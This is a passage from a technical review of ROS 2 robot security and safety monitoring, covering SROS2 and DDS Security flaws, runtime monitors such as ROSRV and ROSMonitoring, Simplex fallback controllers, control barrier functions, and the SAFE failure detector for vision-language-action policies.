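The processor load is a bigger obstacle. It rose from 42.5% to 62.9% while the robots navigated and from 45.2% to 72.3% while they explored, and memory use grew by about 70 megabytes. Deng and colleagues consider this acceptable because the processors still had spare capacity, but a robot running a large learned planner may not. Their prototype is in Python, and a C++ version would probably use fewer resources. SROS2 on its own did not raise processor use significantly in these tests, which suggests that ordinary encryption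 adds little load, at least for tasks like these.

The scheme does not stop a robot from flooding the others with messages. Deng and colleagues describe such insider attacks as an open problem.

### Revocation since 2022

The ROS 2 maintainers acknowledged the four flaws. According to the abstract of the 2022 paper, they had implemented the suggested mitigation in the latest SROS2. According to the body, however, the development version of ROS 2 had only gained instructions for revoking certificates by hand, and a complete, automatic solution did not exist yet.

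The certificate revocation lists in the Humble release, which Canonical compares to a blocklist, still need manual work. If a robot is stolen, somebody has to notice, sign a new list and send it to the robots that should refuse the stolen robot's certificate.

A change of permissions is harder to enforce. *Data Distribution and Redistribution* (Lauser, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes how DDS ties a permissions file to a certificate by name. If the owner revokes the cleaning robot's certificate and issues a new one under the same name, Monday's permissions file would apparently match the new certificate too. The owner would also need to change the name, or wait for Monday's file to expire.

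Xia, Gao and Shi (2025) tested Humble in *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems* and listed two ways to invalidate an enclave. The owner can wait for it to expire, on a date that nobody can change after distribution, or replace every node's security files and restart all the nodes. Both are inconvenient for a working fleet.

Version 1.2 of the DDS Security standard, from 2024, includes a way to withdraw access by replacing the keys that participants share. Lauser and colleagues call this "a huge improvement", though they did not analyse it, and the open-source product OpenDDS had not implemented version 1.2 when they wrote. It is unclear whether any ROS 2 release, including Lyrical Luth, withdraws old rights automatically, so owners should plan to do it by hand, with short validity periods and scheduled restarts.

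### What formal analysis found in the standard

Lauser and colleagues also tested the DDS Security standard with Tamarin, a program that proves or refutes statements about security protocols. Tamarin assumes that the ciphers are unbreakable and that the attacker completely controls the network. Under these conditions, the handshake assures both sides of each other's identity, and someone who later steals a long-term key cannot decrypt earlier sessions. The handshake in this analysis generates fresh Diffie-Hellman keys, which answers Kim and colleagues' objection to fixed ones.

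Encryption kept messages secret but did not guarantee that they were new. Each encrypted message includes a counter value that the sender should never reuse, but the receiver does not check whether it has seen that value before. A recorded command to drive forward could therefore pass as a new one. Lauser and colleagues demonstrated such a replay on OpenDDS with settings that encrypted a message's contents but left its sequence number unprotected. Signing either the sequence number or the whole packet prevents the replay.

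SROS2's default settings sign the whole packet, which should block this replay, but they still reveal the map of nodes. An owner who turns off that signature for speed could make the replay possible again. Encrypting the whole packet would deal with both problems.

*A Formal Analysis of Data Distribution Service Security* (Wang, Li and Guan, 2024) was more critical. As Lauser and colleagues summarise it, an attacker can overload a participant with forged authentication requests, disrupt the unprotected discovery messages and read private details in plain text. Wang and colleagues also concluded that a participant could use somebody else's permissions file, and that none of their security goals held once a participant was malicious. Lauser and colleagues dispute the last point. Their proofs hold for any two honest participants even if others are corrupt, and they object that the earlier analysis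 does not describe its attacks in detail. The claim about permissions files is also hard to reconcile with the standard, which requires names to be compared, but Lauser and colleagues did not test access control, so they have not refuted it.

According to both analyses, too much information travels in plain text. Under version 1.1 of the standard, participants exchange their permission lists during the handshake, before encryption begins. *Network Reconnaissance and Vulnerability Excavation of Secure DDS Systems* (2019) showed that an eavesdropper could use these lists to work out how information flows through a robot and which connections would be worth disrupting. This makes the overfull permissions files a more serious problem, because an eavesdropper can read their contents without access to the robot's disk.

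In version 1.2, all participants can share an additional key that protects the discovery phase. The key keeps out outsiders, but a hijacked camera driver would have it too. Version 1.2 also allows networks that rely on this key alone, without certificates, which Lauser and colleagues consider unsuitable for security-critical uses. The encryption algorithm is unchanged, so replays remain possible in principle.

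### Shared robots and the ROS 1 bridge

Many robots run software from several parties. Xia and colleagues found that 45 of 54 open-source ROS 2 projects used packages from outside developers, and asked what one malicious package, or one malicious robot in a shared fleet, could do to the others.

SROS2 links an enclave to a node only by name, so any program that obtains the enclave's files and uses a matching name gets the same rights. A node can also start new nodes that do not inherit its restrictions. Xia and colleagues simulated an office in which a cleaning robot confined to the public area gained control of a door to a private room that only the delivery robot had permission to open, even though the cryptography worked as intended. An attacker needs a leaked enclave to get past SROS2, so it matters a great deal whether programs on the same computer can read each other's keys.

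Topic permissions are also too coarse for some shared robots. In Autoware, open-source software for self-driving cars, several packages share a topic for positions. Any package with permission to publish there can pose as the localisation program. In one test, false entries from such a package pulled the car's estimated position far from the true one. Data can also leak between topics. Autoware copied details of the car's hardware and software from a restricted topic to a public one meant for displaying errors.

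The ROS 1 bridge undermines permissions more directly. It copies messages between ROS 1 and ROS 2 topics of the same name so older programs keep working. A program can therefore use the unprotected ROS 1 side to read or write messages that SROS2 forbids it to access. In a test by Xia and colleagues, a node without permission for a robot camera's topics received the images through the bridge, turned the picture upside down and shut the operator's viewing window. If the warehouse robot bridged /cmd_vel, any ROS 1 program on the network could drive its wheels.

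The ROS 2 developers acknowledged these findings and discussed them at a project meeting. Xia and colleagues suggest tying each enclave to one node and letting subscribers verify who wrote a message. They also built a tool that lists the topics a package will create, so owners can spot clashes before installing it. The tool found 92.6% of 539 topics, with a false-positive rate of about 3%.

### Altered security tools

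SROS2's security depends on its tools being genuine. The survey *SoK: Security and Privacy of Foundation-Model-Powered Robots* (2026) describes an experiment by Sakib and colleagues in which an altered SROS2 package stole a robot's security credentials. An attacker with those credentials could send false commands or sensor data that the robot would accept as authentic. According to ROS's *Understanding the security keystore*, a single certificate authority may cover an entire fleet, so the theft of its private key would compromise every robot in it.

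Robot owners have many opportunities to install software from unknown publishers. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) counted 74.7 million downloads of ROS-related Docker images, which are ready-made bundles of software. About a tenth of those downloads were of images from outside the major verified publishers, though the paper points out that these images are not necessarily malicious. One proposed remedy is attestation, which uses a security chip to provide evidence of what software a participant is running. Wagner, Birnstill and Beyerer (2024) add this to DDS in *DDS Security+*.

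### Flaws in DDS products

Programming errors in the middleware can undermine security even when the standard is well designed. *A Security Analysis of the Data Distribution Service (DDS) Protocol* (Maggi, Vosseler and colleagues, 2022), published by the security firm Trend Micro, examined six DDS products, including Fast DDS, Cyclone DDS and Connext. The research mainly used fuzzing, which means feeding a program malformed inputs to trigger failures. It led to 13 new entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws.

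Nine of the 13 flaws were programming errors. Five affected the code that reads network packets and four the code that reads configuration files. A malformed packet could crash a node and, in some cases, might allow an attacker to run code on the robot. According to the paper's introduction, vendors have patched or mitigated the flaws, but the paper's detailed list marks two flaws, both in Gurum DDS, as unpatched.

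The other four entries describe the same weakness in the standard, each in a different product. A participant has to answer discovery messages even though anyone can forge the sender's address, so an attacker can direct the answers at a victim. The answers came to about 2 times the original traffic for Connext, 10 times for Fast DDS, 19 times for OpenDDS and 33 times for CoreDX. Vendors have reduced the problem, but Maggi and colleagues expect that fixing it fully will require changes to the standard.

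They also searched the public internet for a month and received answers from 643 DDS hosts in 34 countries, although DDS is not meant to be reachable from the internet. At least 68 of the hosts ran outdated versions. The team could not tell how many control robots because it avoided deeper scans that might have disturbed physical equipment. Many may belong to telecommunications, cloud or research organisations, which also use DDS.

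A later audit, X41 D-Sec's *Audit and Fuzzing of Cyclone DDS* (2024), was more encouraging. It found two vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and one of low.

### Which flaws a patch can cure

| Where the flaw lies | Examples | What cures it |
|---|---|---|
| DDS standard | Permission lists in plain text, replayed messages, forged discovery messages | A revised standard that products then adopt; stricter settings already stop the replays |
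| DDS products | Crashes caused by malformed packets or files | A patch |
| Design of SROS2 | Old permissions stay valid, new ones need a restart, enclaves depend on names | A redesign; manual revocation helps in part |
| Default settings | Packets signed but not encrypted | A patch for new robots, new security files for existing ones |
| Deployment | Overfull permissions files, leaked keys, a ROS 1 bridge, DDS on the public internet | Changes by the owner |

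After updating a robot's software, owners can easily overlook that its governance file keeps the old default setting until they generate and sign a new file.

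## ROSRV and ROSMonitoring: checking robot messages against written rules

A runtime monitor can detect dangerous velocity commands, which DDS Security cannot do. In the simplest kind, an engineer writes a rule in a formal language, and software checks the robot's messages against it while the robot works. Computer scientists call this runtime verification.

Runtime monitoring is less thorough than the model checking that Deng and colleagues applied to ROS 2, because a monitor checks only the current run. But a monitor needs no model of the robot's internal workings, so it can check the behaviour of a neural network that nobody knows how to verify.

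### ROSRV and the LandShark

In *ROSRV*, Huang, Erdogan and colleagues (2014) built monitors for ROS 1 and tried them on the LandShark, an unmanned ground vehicle with a paintball gun. Neither ROS nor the LandShark's own software prevented the vehicle from shooting itself or accelerating so hard that it tipped over.

ROSRV runs its own program, RVMaster, at the address nodes use to reach ROS 1's central name server, and hides the real server behind a firewall. When a subscriber requests a publisher's address, RVMaster returns a monitor's address instead. The monitor then receives every message and can pass it on, change it or drop it, without any changes to the nodes.

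Under the rule for the gun, when a message reports the turret's tilt, the monitor sets a flag to "safe" if the angle is above −0.45 radians and to "unsafe" otherwise. The monitor drops any trigger message that arrives while the flag is "unsafe". The flag starts as "unsafe", so the gun cannot fire before the first tilt report. However, the flag keeps its value until the next report, so if the reports stopped while the gun was pointing in a safe direction, the monitor would keep allowing shots wherever the gun turned next. A better rule would also require a recent tilt report.

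In the demonstration, the LandShark could no longer shoot itself but could still shoot at the ground. Another monitor kept the vehicle inside a set zone at the same time.

ROSRV also controls access through a policy file that lists which machines may create a node with a given name, publish or subscribe on a topic, or issue commands such as shutting down a node. For example, the policy could allow only the operator's computers to publish on the trigger topic. Huang and colleagues ran hostile nodes on a second machine, and these could not publish on protected topics, shut down other nodes or impersonate them.

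RVMaster recognises machines by their IP addresses, because ROS 1 nodes choose their own names. Huang and colleagues admit that this does not stop an attacker who forges an address or runs a program on a trusted machine. SROS2's certificates are a much stronger form of identification.

Monitoring added a few milliseconds of delay to messages on the LandShark when it ran more than ten nodes. The team expected problems with a large number of nodes because all the monitors ran in one process.

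### A speed rule and a short trace

Suppose the owner of the warehouse robot wants this rule: never command more than 0.5 metres per second while a person is within 2 metres. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, it becomes

G(*d* ≤ 2 → *v* ≤ 0.5)

where *d* is the latest reported distance to a person in metres and *v* is the latest commanded speed. The arrow means "if … then", and G means that the condition in brackets must hold at every step. *ROS2 Communication Security Vulnerability Detection Based on Formal Method* (2024) lists the other common operators: F for "at some time in the future", X for "at the next step" and U for "until".

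The monitor subscribes to both topics and checks the condition whenever a message arrives. Without any intervention, a short run might look like this:

| Time (s) | New message | *d* (m) | *v* (m/s) | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Person at 3.5 m | 3.5 | 0 | Holds |
| 0.1 | Drive at 1.2 m/s | 3.5 | 1.2 | Holds |
| 0.5 | Person at 1.8 m | 1.8 | 1.2 | Broken |
| 0.6 | Drive at 0.4 m/s | 1.8 | 0.4 | Holds |
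| 0.8 | Drive at 0.9 m/s | 1.8 | 0.9 | Broken |
| 1.2 | Person at 2.6 m | 2.6 | 0.9 | Holds |

A monitor that only reports would raise alarms at 0.5 and 0.8 seconds, but the wheels would still receive the command to drive at 0.9 metres per second. A monitor that blocks would drop that command, so the latest speed would remain 0.4 metres per second and the condition would hold.

Blocking does not help at 0.5 seconds, though, because there is no message to drop. The planner's command to drive at 1.2 metres per second was acceptable when sent and became dangerous only because a person came closer. The monitor has to send a slower command itself or hand control to another program.

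The choice of operator also affects whether a monitor can prove or disprove a rule. One bad message breaks a rule with G, but no run can prove that the rule will always hold. If a rule with F says "the robot eventually reaches bay four", arrival proves it, but waiting can never disprove it, because the robot might still arrive later. Engineers can add a deadline, such as 60 seconds, so that the monitor can detect a failure.

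### ROSMonitoring and its oracle

By 2020, the latest version of ROSRV worked only on a ROS 1 release whose support had ended in 2014. Partly for this reason, Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) built a new framework, ROSMonitoring, which works with several ROS releases. Its monitor intercepts messages, and a separate program, called the oracle, checks them against the written rules.

ROSMonitoring inserts a monitor by renaming topics. On the warehouse robot, the planner would publish on /cmd_vel_mon while the motor controller continued to listen to /cmd_vel, so the planner's messages could reach the controller only through the monitor. The monitor translates each message into JSON, a common text format, sends it to the oracle and waits for a verdict. If the verdict is favourable, the monitor publishes the message on /cmd_vel.

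The monitor and the oracle exchange only JSON, so an engineer can change the rule language without changing the robot's code. Ferrando and colleagues supplied two oracles, including Reelay, which supports logics with time limits.

The owner chooses for each topic whether the monitor logs messages or filters them. A monitor that only logs can read messages without delaying them, and the robot keeps running if the monitor crashes. A filtering monitor can stop a bad command, but it delays the good ones, and if it crashes, the planner's commands no longer reach the wheels.

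Ferrando and colleagues tested filtering on a simulation of Curiosity, NASA's Mars rover. The rule limited the wheel speed to 10 in a turn and 15 when driving straight, in the simulation's own units. The monitor discarded commands above those limits, including commands for fast turns that could have made the rover crash. The team picked the limits by trial and calls them arbitrary. The test shows that the filter works, but the rover's safety still depends on how well the limits are chosen.

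They also measured the overhead with ten nodes that each published on one topic. At a total of 1,000 messages a second, the monitors had almost no effect and delayed messages by less than a millisecond. At 5,000 messages a second, a single monitor made the system almost four times slower, while ten monitors, one per topic, added only about 9%. Delays at this rate could reach several seconds. At 10,000 messages a second, even ten monitors could not keep up. The bottleneck is the connection to the oracle, which handles messages one at a time to preserve their order.

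Message order matters because a late message can change the monitor's verdict. If the network delayed the table's 1.8-metre reading until after 0.8 seconds, the monitor would check the command to drive at 0.9 metres per second against the old 3.5-metre reading and let it through. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Saadat, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) added support for ordering messages across topics and extended monitoring to ROS services, in which one node sends a request and another replies.

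The Autonomy and Verification research group reports using the framework outside its test cases, in several scenarios at the RAIN Hub, a British research programme on robots for the nuclear industry.

### Rules for whole tasks in ROS 2

Some rules concern tasks that last a minute or more, such as driving to a shelf. ROS 2 calls these tasks actions. A client node sends a goal, a server node accepts or rejects it, and the server reports progress until it returns a result. The client can also cancel the goal. ROS 2 spreads this exchange over two topics and three services, and earlier versions of ROSMonitoring could not match messages belonging to the same task. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) added this matching by tracking each goal's identifier.

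Blocking an action takes more care than dropping a velocity command. If the monitor just discarded a forbidden goal, the client would keep waiting for an answer, so the monitor sends back a rejection. If the server has already accepted the goal, the monitor has to cancel it, because suppressing the progress reports would only hide them from the client while the robot carried on.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested this on a simulated Husky, a wheeled robot, with an arm and a gripper. The navigation software did not know where the arm was, and the arm software did not know whether the robot was driving. Three rules coordinated them:

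- G(navigation request → arm folded or in its carrying position)
- G(arm request → not navigating)
- G(request to open the gripper → not navigating)

In one scenario, the unmonitored robot unfolded its arm while driving. In the other, it was meant to carry a box five metres but dropped it after two because it received a request to open its gripper. With the monitor on, the robot rejected both requests and kept driving to its destination. Neither the navigation software nor the arm software needed changes.

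The evidence is limited to these two scenarios. Both began with the arm in a permitted position, so neither tested whether the monitor would prevent the robot from driving with its arm extended.

The published rules also seem to leave a gap. A robot standing still with its arm folded could accept a request to unfold it, then receive a navigation request before the arm has visibly moved. The rules allow the first request because the robot is not navigating, and the second because the arm still counts as folded. The robot then drives off while its arm unfolds, without breaking any of the three rules. A fourth rule could forbid navigation while an arm movement is in progress, but someone would have to anticipate this case to write it.

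To measure the overhead, Paltrinieri and Ferrando ran very short tasks that computed number sequences, with an oracle that approved everything. Across 7,600 combinations of settings, the median run took 6.5 times as long with monitoring as without it. In the largest test, 400 tasks took 8.77 seconds with monitoring and 0.88 seconds without it.

These ratios are large mainly because the tasks were so short. With one client and one server, monitoring added roughly 5 to 8 milliseconds per task. A five-metre drive at 1 metre per second takes 5 seconds, so an extra 8 milliseconds would lengthen it by 0.16%. The true figure would probably be higher, because a long drive produces many progress reports and the monitor sends each one to the oracle. The test ran one task at a time, so it does not show how much delay queuing would add if several ran at once.

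Evaluating a rule also takes time, but the delay can be small. *GARV* (2026) measured averages of 0.54 to 0.69 milliseconds for the rule check alone in RoboGuard, which uses a language model to derive its rules.

### How far away the monitor must act

A robot needs room to stop. If it travels at speed *v*, reacts after a delay *t* and then brakes with deceleration *a*, its stopping distance is

*v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

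At 1.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the robot travels 0.30 metres before it starts to brake and 0.56 metres while braking. The total is 0.86 metres, so a monitor that intervenes when an obstacle is 0.5 metres away is too late. The braking part grows with the square of the speed:

| Speed (m/s) | Before braking (m) | While braking (m) | Total (m) |
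|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| 3.0 | 0.60 | 2.25 | 2.85 |

The delay includes the time the sensor, the monitor and the motor controller take. For a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, another 8 milliseconds of delay would add about a centimetre to the stopping distance. An overloaded monitor that delayed messages by 2 seconds would add 3 metres.

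The formula assumes the obstacle is stationary. The robot in the example takes 0.95 seconds to stop, and a person walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second covers 1.33 metres in that time. Together they cover 2.19 metres, so they would collide even if the monitor acted when the person was 2 metres away.

The speed rule from the trace has a similar weakness, because it limits the commanded speed rather than the robot's actual speed. Slowing from 1.5 to 0.5 metres per second takes 0.8 metres under the same assumptions. If the robot is to reach 0.5 metres per second by the time it is 2 metres from a standing person, the command to slow down has to come when the robot is still 2.8 metres away.

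A formal proof about a monitor can also leave out the robot's physical braking. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) wrote a small safety program for a Scout Mini, a four-wheeled rover intended to inspect a nuclear site. The program had to stop the rover whenever it detected an obstacle within 5 centimetres. They verified with a model checker that the program met this requirement, then tested the complete system in simulation and in a laboratory.

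With the delay and braking assumed above, the rover can stop within 5 centimetres only at speeds up to 0.2 metres per second. The real rover may react faster or brake harder, but the proof covers only the decision to stop, so it does not guarantee that the rover stops in time. Benjumea and colleagues also exclude sensor processing and ROS communication from their verification.

### Simplex and the fallback controller

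The Simplex architecture provides a fallback controller to drive the robot once a monitor raises an alarm. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a high-performance controller that does the normal work and can be arbitrarily complex, since it needs no safety guarantee. The fallback controller is simpler and may be slower, but its designers can guarantee that it keeps the robot safe. A decision module checks the robot's state and the proposed actions, and switches to the fallback when it detects danger.

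The switch has to happen while the fallback can still keep the robot safe. A fallback that simply brakes can do this only while the free distance ahead is longer than the robot's stopping distance. For more complicated machines, engineers calculate a region of attraction, the set of states from which the fallback is certain to return the machine to a stable state.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, put such a system on a Scout Mini rover running ROS 2. A neural network steered the rover along a corridor using distances from a LiDAR. The fallback controller also used the LiDAR and divided the space around the rover into three zones. It limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second in the outer zone and 1 metre per second in the middle zone. If an obstacle entered the inner zone, it stopped the rover, and a person had to confirm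 before the neural network could drive again.

The network and the fallback controller ran on one board, in separate virtual machines created by a hypervisor, which is software that divides one computer into several isolated ones. Only the network's machine had internet access. The other controlled the LiDAR and the motors, so an intruder who took over the network's machine could not simply switch off the monitor. Passing data between the two machines and back took 10 microseconds or less in over 99% of cases.

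In the tests, the rover drove at a wall at almost its top speed of about 3 metres per second and stopped before hitting it. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of it, the fallback controller triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the time between two LiDAR scans. The team then simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed range to 2 metres per second. The rover began to weave between the walls, but the fallback controller slowed it down in the zones and it reached the end of the corridor.

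Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the attack was mild, and it did not test whether an intruder could escape from the network's virtual machine. They made the zones at the rover's sides smaller than those in front because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in the corridor, which was only about two metres wide. The rover therefore had less protection against a fast sideways approach to a wall. They set the zones' speed limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor, so another floor might need different limits.

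### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the learned controller's command altogether. A control barrier function can change the command just enough to keep it safe. An engineer chooses a function *h* of the robot's state *x* that is zero or positive when the robot is safe and negative when it is not. Every command must then satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*·*h*(*x*)

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes under that command and *α* is a positive constant. (The general definition allows any suitable increasing function of *h* in place of *α*·*h*.) If the robot moves according to d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the command, the left side equals ∇*h*(*x*)·(*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*). The inequality therefore tells the engineer which values of *u* are allowed.

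When *h* is large, the robot is far from danger and *h* is allowed to fall quickly. As *h* approaches zero, it has to fall more slowly, and at zero it must not fall at all. A robot that starts in a safe state and always obeys the inequality stays safe.

Suppose the warehouse robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from an obstacle straight ahead at distance *d*. The engineer chooses *h* = *d* − 0.5. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v*, and the inequality becomes

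*v* ≤ *α*·(*d* − 0.5)

With *α* = 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 1.5 metres per second when the obstacle is 2 metres away, and up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre away. At 0.5 metres, the robot must stop. If the planner commands 1.5 metres per second at a distance of 1 metre, a safety filter reduces this to 0.5, the nearest allowed speed.

The choice of *α* has to suit the brakes. With *α* = 1, following the limit from 1.5 metres per second requires a deceleration of at most 1.5 metres per second squared, which is within the 2 assumed earlier. With *α* = 2, the robot could stay at 1.5 metres per second until the obstacle was 1.25 metres away, but it would then need to brake at 3 metres per second squared, which is more than it can manage. A more careful design includes the braking distance in *h* and adds a margin for the delay.

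Feng and colleagues suggest the share of time a robot satisfies its barrier inequalities as one measure of its controllability. For a real robot, this share can fall below 100% because the equations of motion are approximate and the sensors are noisy.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) write in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that safety filters have to solve an optimisation problem while the robot runs and can cause chattering, in which the command flips rapidly back and forth. The drawback of Simplex is that the robot can use its fast controller only inside the region where engineers have certified the fallback, which is small when they estimate it cautiously. Jäger and colleagues reduce this problem by preparing several fallback controllers and working out the safe region for the current situation. Their system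 kept a path-following robot safe when they injected faults and when a neural network trained to imitate another driver was in control.

### Unforeseen cases, false inputs and dangerous stops

A written rule covers only the cases its author foresaw. The speed rule for the warehouse robot does not mention children, forklifts or a crate that sticks out by half a metre. Learned detectors such as SAFE instead look for signs of failure inside the robot's model, so they don't need a rule for each danger.

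A monitor also depends on the accuracy of the messages it receives. If a hijacked sensor driver or a false LiDAR echo made the nearest person appear to be 10 metres away, the speed rule would allow full speed. On Nesti and colleagues' rover, the neural network and the fallback controller got their distances from the same LiDAR, so one false reading could cause errors in both.

Missing messages are also a risk, because the monitor keeps using the last distance it received. ROS 2 lets developers set a deadline for each topic, but Lee and colleagues point out that this setting only signals a late message and does not enforce anything. The monitor needs its own rule for missing messages, such as slowing the robot when no distance has arrived for 0.3 seconds.

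An attacker might also bypass the monitor. ROSMonitoring only renames the planner's topic, so without SROS2 any other node can still publish directly on /cmd_vel. The owner can prevent this by giving the monitor its own enclave and making it the only program with permission to publish on /cmd_vel. The planner would keep permission only for /cmd_vel_mon. Combining the two defences also deals with the hijacked planner, at least for dangers that the rules describe, because its commands can reach the wheels only through the monitor.

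Stopping a robot can be dangerous. A warehouse robot can usually stand still without harming anyone, though it may block an emergency exit. A drone that switches off its rotors falls, and a two-legged robot that freezes mid-step may topple onto somebody. The fallback controllers for these two robots have to keep working after the alarm, for instance to land the drone or bring the walking robot's other foot down. This requires working sensors and more software than a brake does, so the fallback is harder to verify.

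Nesti and colleagues also tested a machine that cannot safely stop, an inverted pendulum whose motor must keep moving to hold a rod upright. When a strong push took the rod close to the point where the neural network would have lost control, the monitor switched to a simpler controller, which steadied the rod before the network took over again. The system had 4 milliseconds for each control cycle, and the slowest of 10,000 cycles took 3.98 milliseconds.

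## SAFE: detecting when a learned robot policy is about to fail

A VLA model can fail at its task while obeying every written rule. Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup in a box. The gripper closes a centimetre to the left of the cup, then the arm moves to the box and opens the empty gripper. The arm keeps to its speed limit and stays inside its zone, so a monitor like those in ROSRV and ROSMonitoring would let every command through.

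An engineer could add a rule that the gripper must be holding something before the arm moves away, but that rule would be wrong for pressing a button or closing a drawer. A VLA model also accepts instructions that the rule writers did not anticipate. Fumbled grasps are only one kind of failure. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) describes others, including getting stuck, staying idle and moving unpredictably in free space.

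According to *SAFE* (2025), VLA models succeed in up to 80–90% of attempts at tasks they were trained on, but only 30–60% of attempts at new ones. Most earlier failure detectors covered a single task, so engineers had to collect new runs and train a new detector for each additional task. Others raised an alarm whenever a scene looked unfamiliar, which works poorly for VLA models because they are often used in unfamiliar scenes and handle some of them well. The SAFE detector is meant to work on tasks it was not trained on.

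### From internal features to an alarm

Each layer of a VLA model produces a long list of numbers, and the model converts the last list into a movement. SAFE copies that last list, the model's internal features.

SAFE bases its choice of these features on plots of them for π0-FAST, one of the three VLA models in the study. When the robot was failing, the features fell into the same region of the plot, even in different tasks. In one run, the robot dropped a pot halfway through, and the features moved into this "failure zone". But OpenVLA's failures formed small, scattered clusters, and on a real robot arm the plot showed no clear separation between success and failure.

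A small neural network then converts the features *e* at each moment into a number between 0 and 1. In one version of SAFE, the failure score is the running total of these numbers:

*s*ₜ = *σ*(*g*(*e*₁)) + *σ*(*g*(*e*₂)) + … + *σ*(*g*(*e*ₜ))

where *g* is the network and *σ* is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. SAFE raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, which has its own value for each moment. With invented numbers, a run with a fumbled grasp at the fourth moment might look like this:

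| Moment | Network output | Failure score | Threshold | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | No |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | No |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.1 | No |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | No |
| 5 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Yes |

A running total can only grow, even in a successful run, so a fixed threshold would tend to be too high at the start or too low at the end. A second version of SAFE uses an LSTM, a network that retains information from earlier moments, and its score stays between 0 and 1. After an alarm, the robot can abort the task, hand control to a person, or switch to a fallback controller if one exists for that task.

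Training needs both successful and failed runs, but only one label per run, so nobody has to mark when a run went wrong. The network is so small that training usually takes less than a minute, and running it adds less than a millisecond per decision, under 1% of the computing time of π0 or π0-FAST.

Ma and colleagues object that SAFE, which is trained with a single label for each run, learns to treat every moment of a failed run as failure, including the beginning, when the robot was still behaving normally. This objection follows directly from how SAFE is trained. They also show two runs in which SAFE raised the alarm too early or too late, but they picked those runs to illustrate the problem their own detector is meant to solve, so the runs don't show how often it happens.

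### Tests in simulation and on a real arm

SAFE tested its detector on OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, mostly in two simulators. LIBERO-10 has ten long tasks, three of which were kept out of training. SimplerEnv has four usable tasks for each of two robots, and one task per robot was kept out. In the physical test, π0-FAST controlled a Franka Emika Panda arm in 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, putting a lid on a pot and unfolding a cloth. Each task had 30 successful and 30 failed runs, and three tasks were kept out of training.

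The SAFE paper measures accuracy with ROC-AUC, the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing scores 50, and a perfect detector scores 100. The table compares the running-total version of SAFE with whichever rival method did best on new tasks.

| Model and setting | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, new tasks | Best rival, new tasks |
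|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 72.7 | 73.5 | 69.5 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 90.1 | 80.4 | 85.3 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 73.5 | 73.3 | 75.2 |
| π0 (a reproduction), SimplerEnv | 89.5 | 84.8 | 74.7 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 86.8 | 64.2 | 60.3 |

The strongest rival differed from row to row, and SAFE had the highest average in simulation. On the real arm, shown in the last row, SAFE did fairly well on familiar tasks, but on new ones it scored a failed run above a successful one in only 64 of 100 pairs. Its lead over the best rival was also smaller than the variation between repeated tests with different tasks held out. The team suspects that failures on the real arm were too varied to share one pattern.

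LIBERO stops a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs always last longer, and a detector that only counted time would look perfect. SAFE avoided this by scoring all LIBERO runs of a task at the same length.

To measure warning time, people watched recordings of the failed runs and marked the moment at which they would have intervened. SAFE often raised its alarm before that moment. With π0-FAST in LIBERO-10, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. Such an early alarm leaves plenty of time to react, but the robot has hardly moved by then, so the score may reflect a difficult task or starting position rather than a mistake in progress. The paper reports warning times as a fraction of the run, not in seconds, so it is hard to tell whether a particular robot could stop in time.

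### Setting the threshold with 19 successful runs

SAFE sets its threshold by conformal prediction, a method that uses past runs to limit the rate of false alarms. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of the calculation. Its detector gives each run a peak score, which is the highest score at any moment in the run.

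For each task, they recorded *N* = 19 successful runs and sorted the 19 peak scores from lowest to highest. They wanted at most a share *α* = 0.05 of successful runs to cause a false alarm. The rule is to use the score in position

*k* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Here *k* = ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores.

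This works because the peak score of a twentieth successful run, under the same conditions as the other 19, is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The run causes a false alarm only if it ranks highest, which has a 1 in 20 chance, or 5%. This holds however the detector computes its scores.

Nineteen is also the smallest number of runs that allows a 5% target. With 18 runs, the formula would select the nineteenth score, but there are only 18. A 1% target needs at least 99 successful runs.

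The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the team might have recorded. An unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. If the runs are independent, there is about a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) that all 19 scores fall within the lowest 90% of scores from successful runs, which would put the real false-alarm rate above 10%. Recording more runs reduces this risk.

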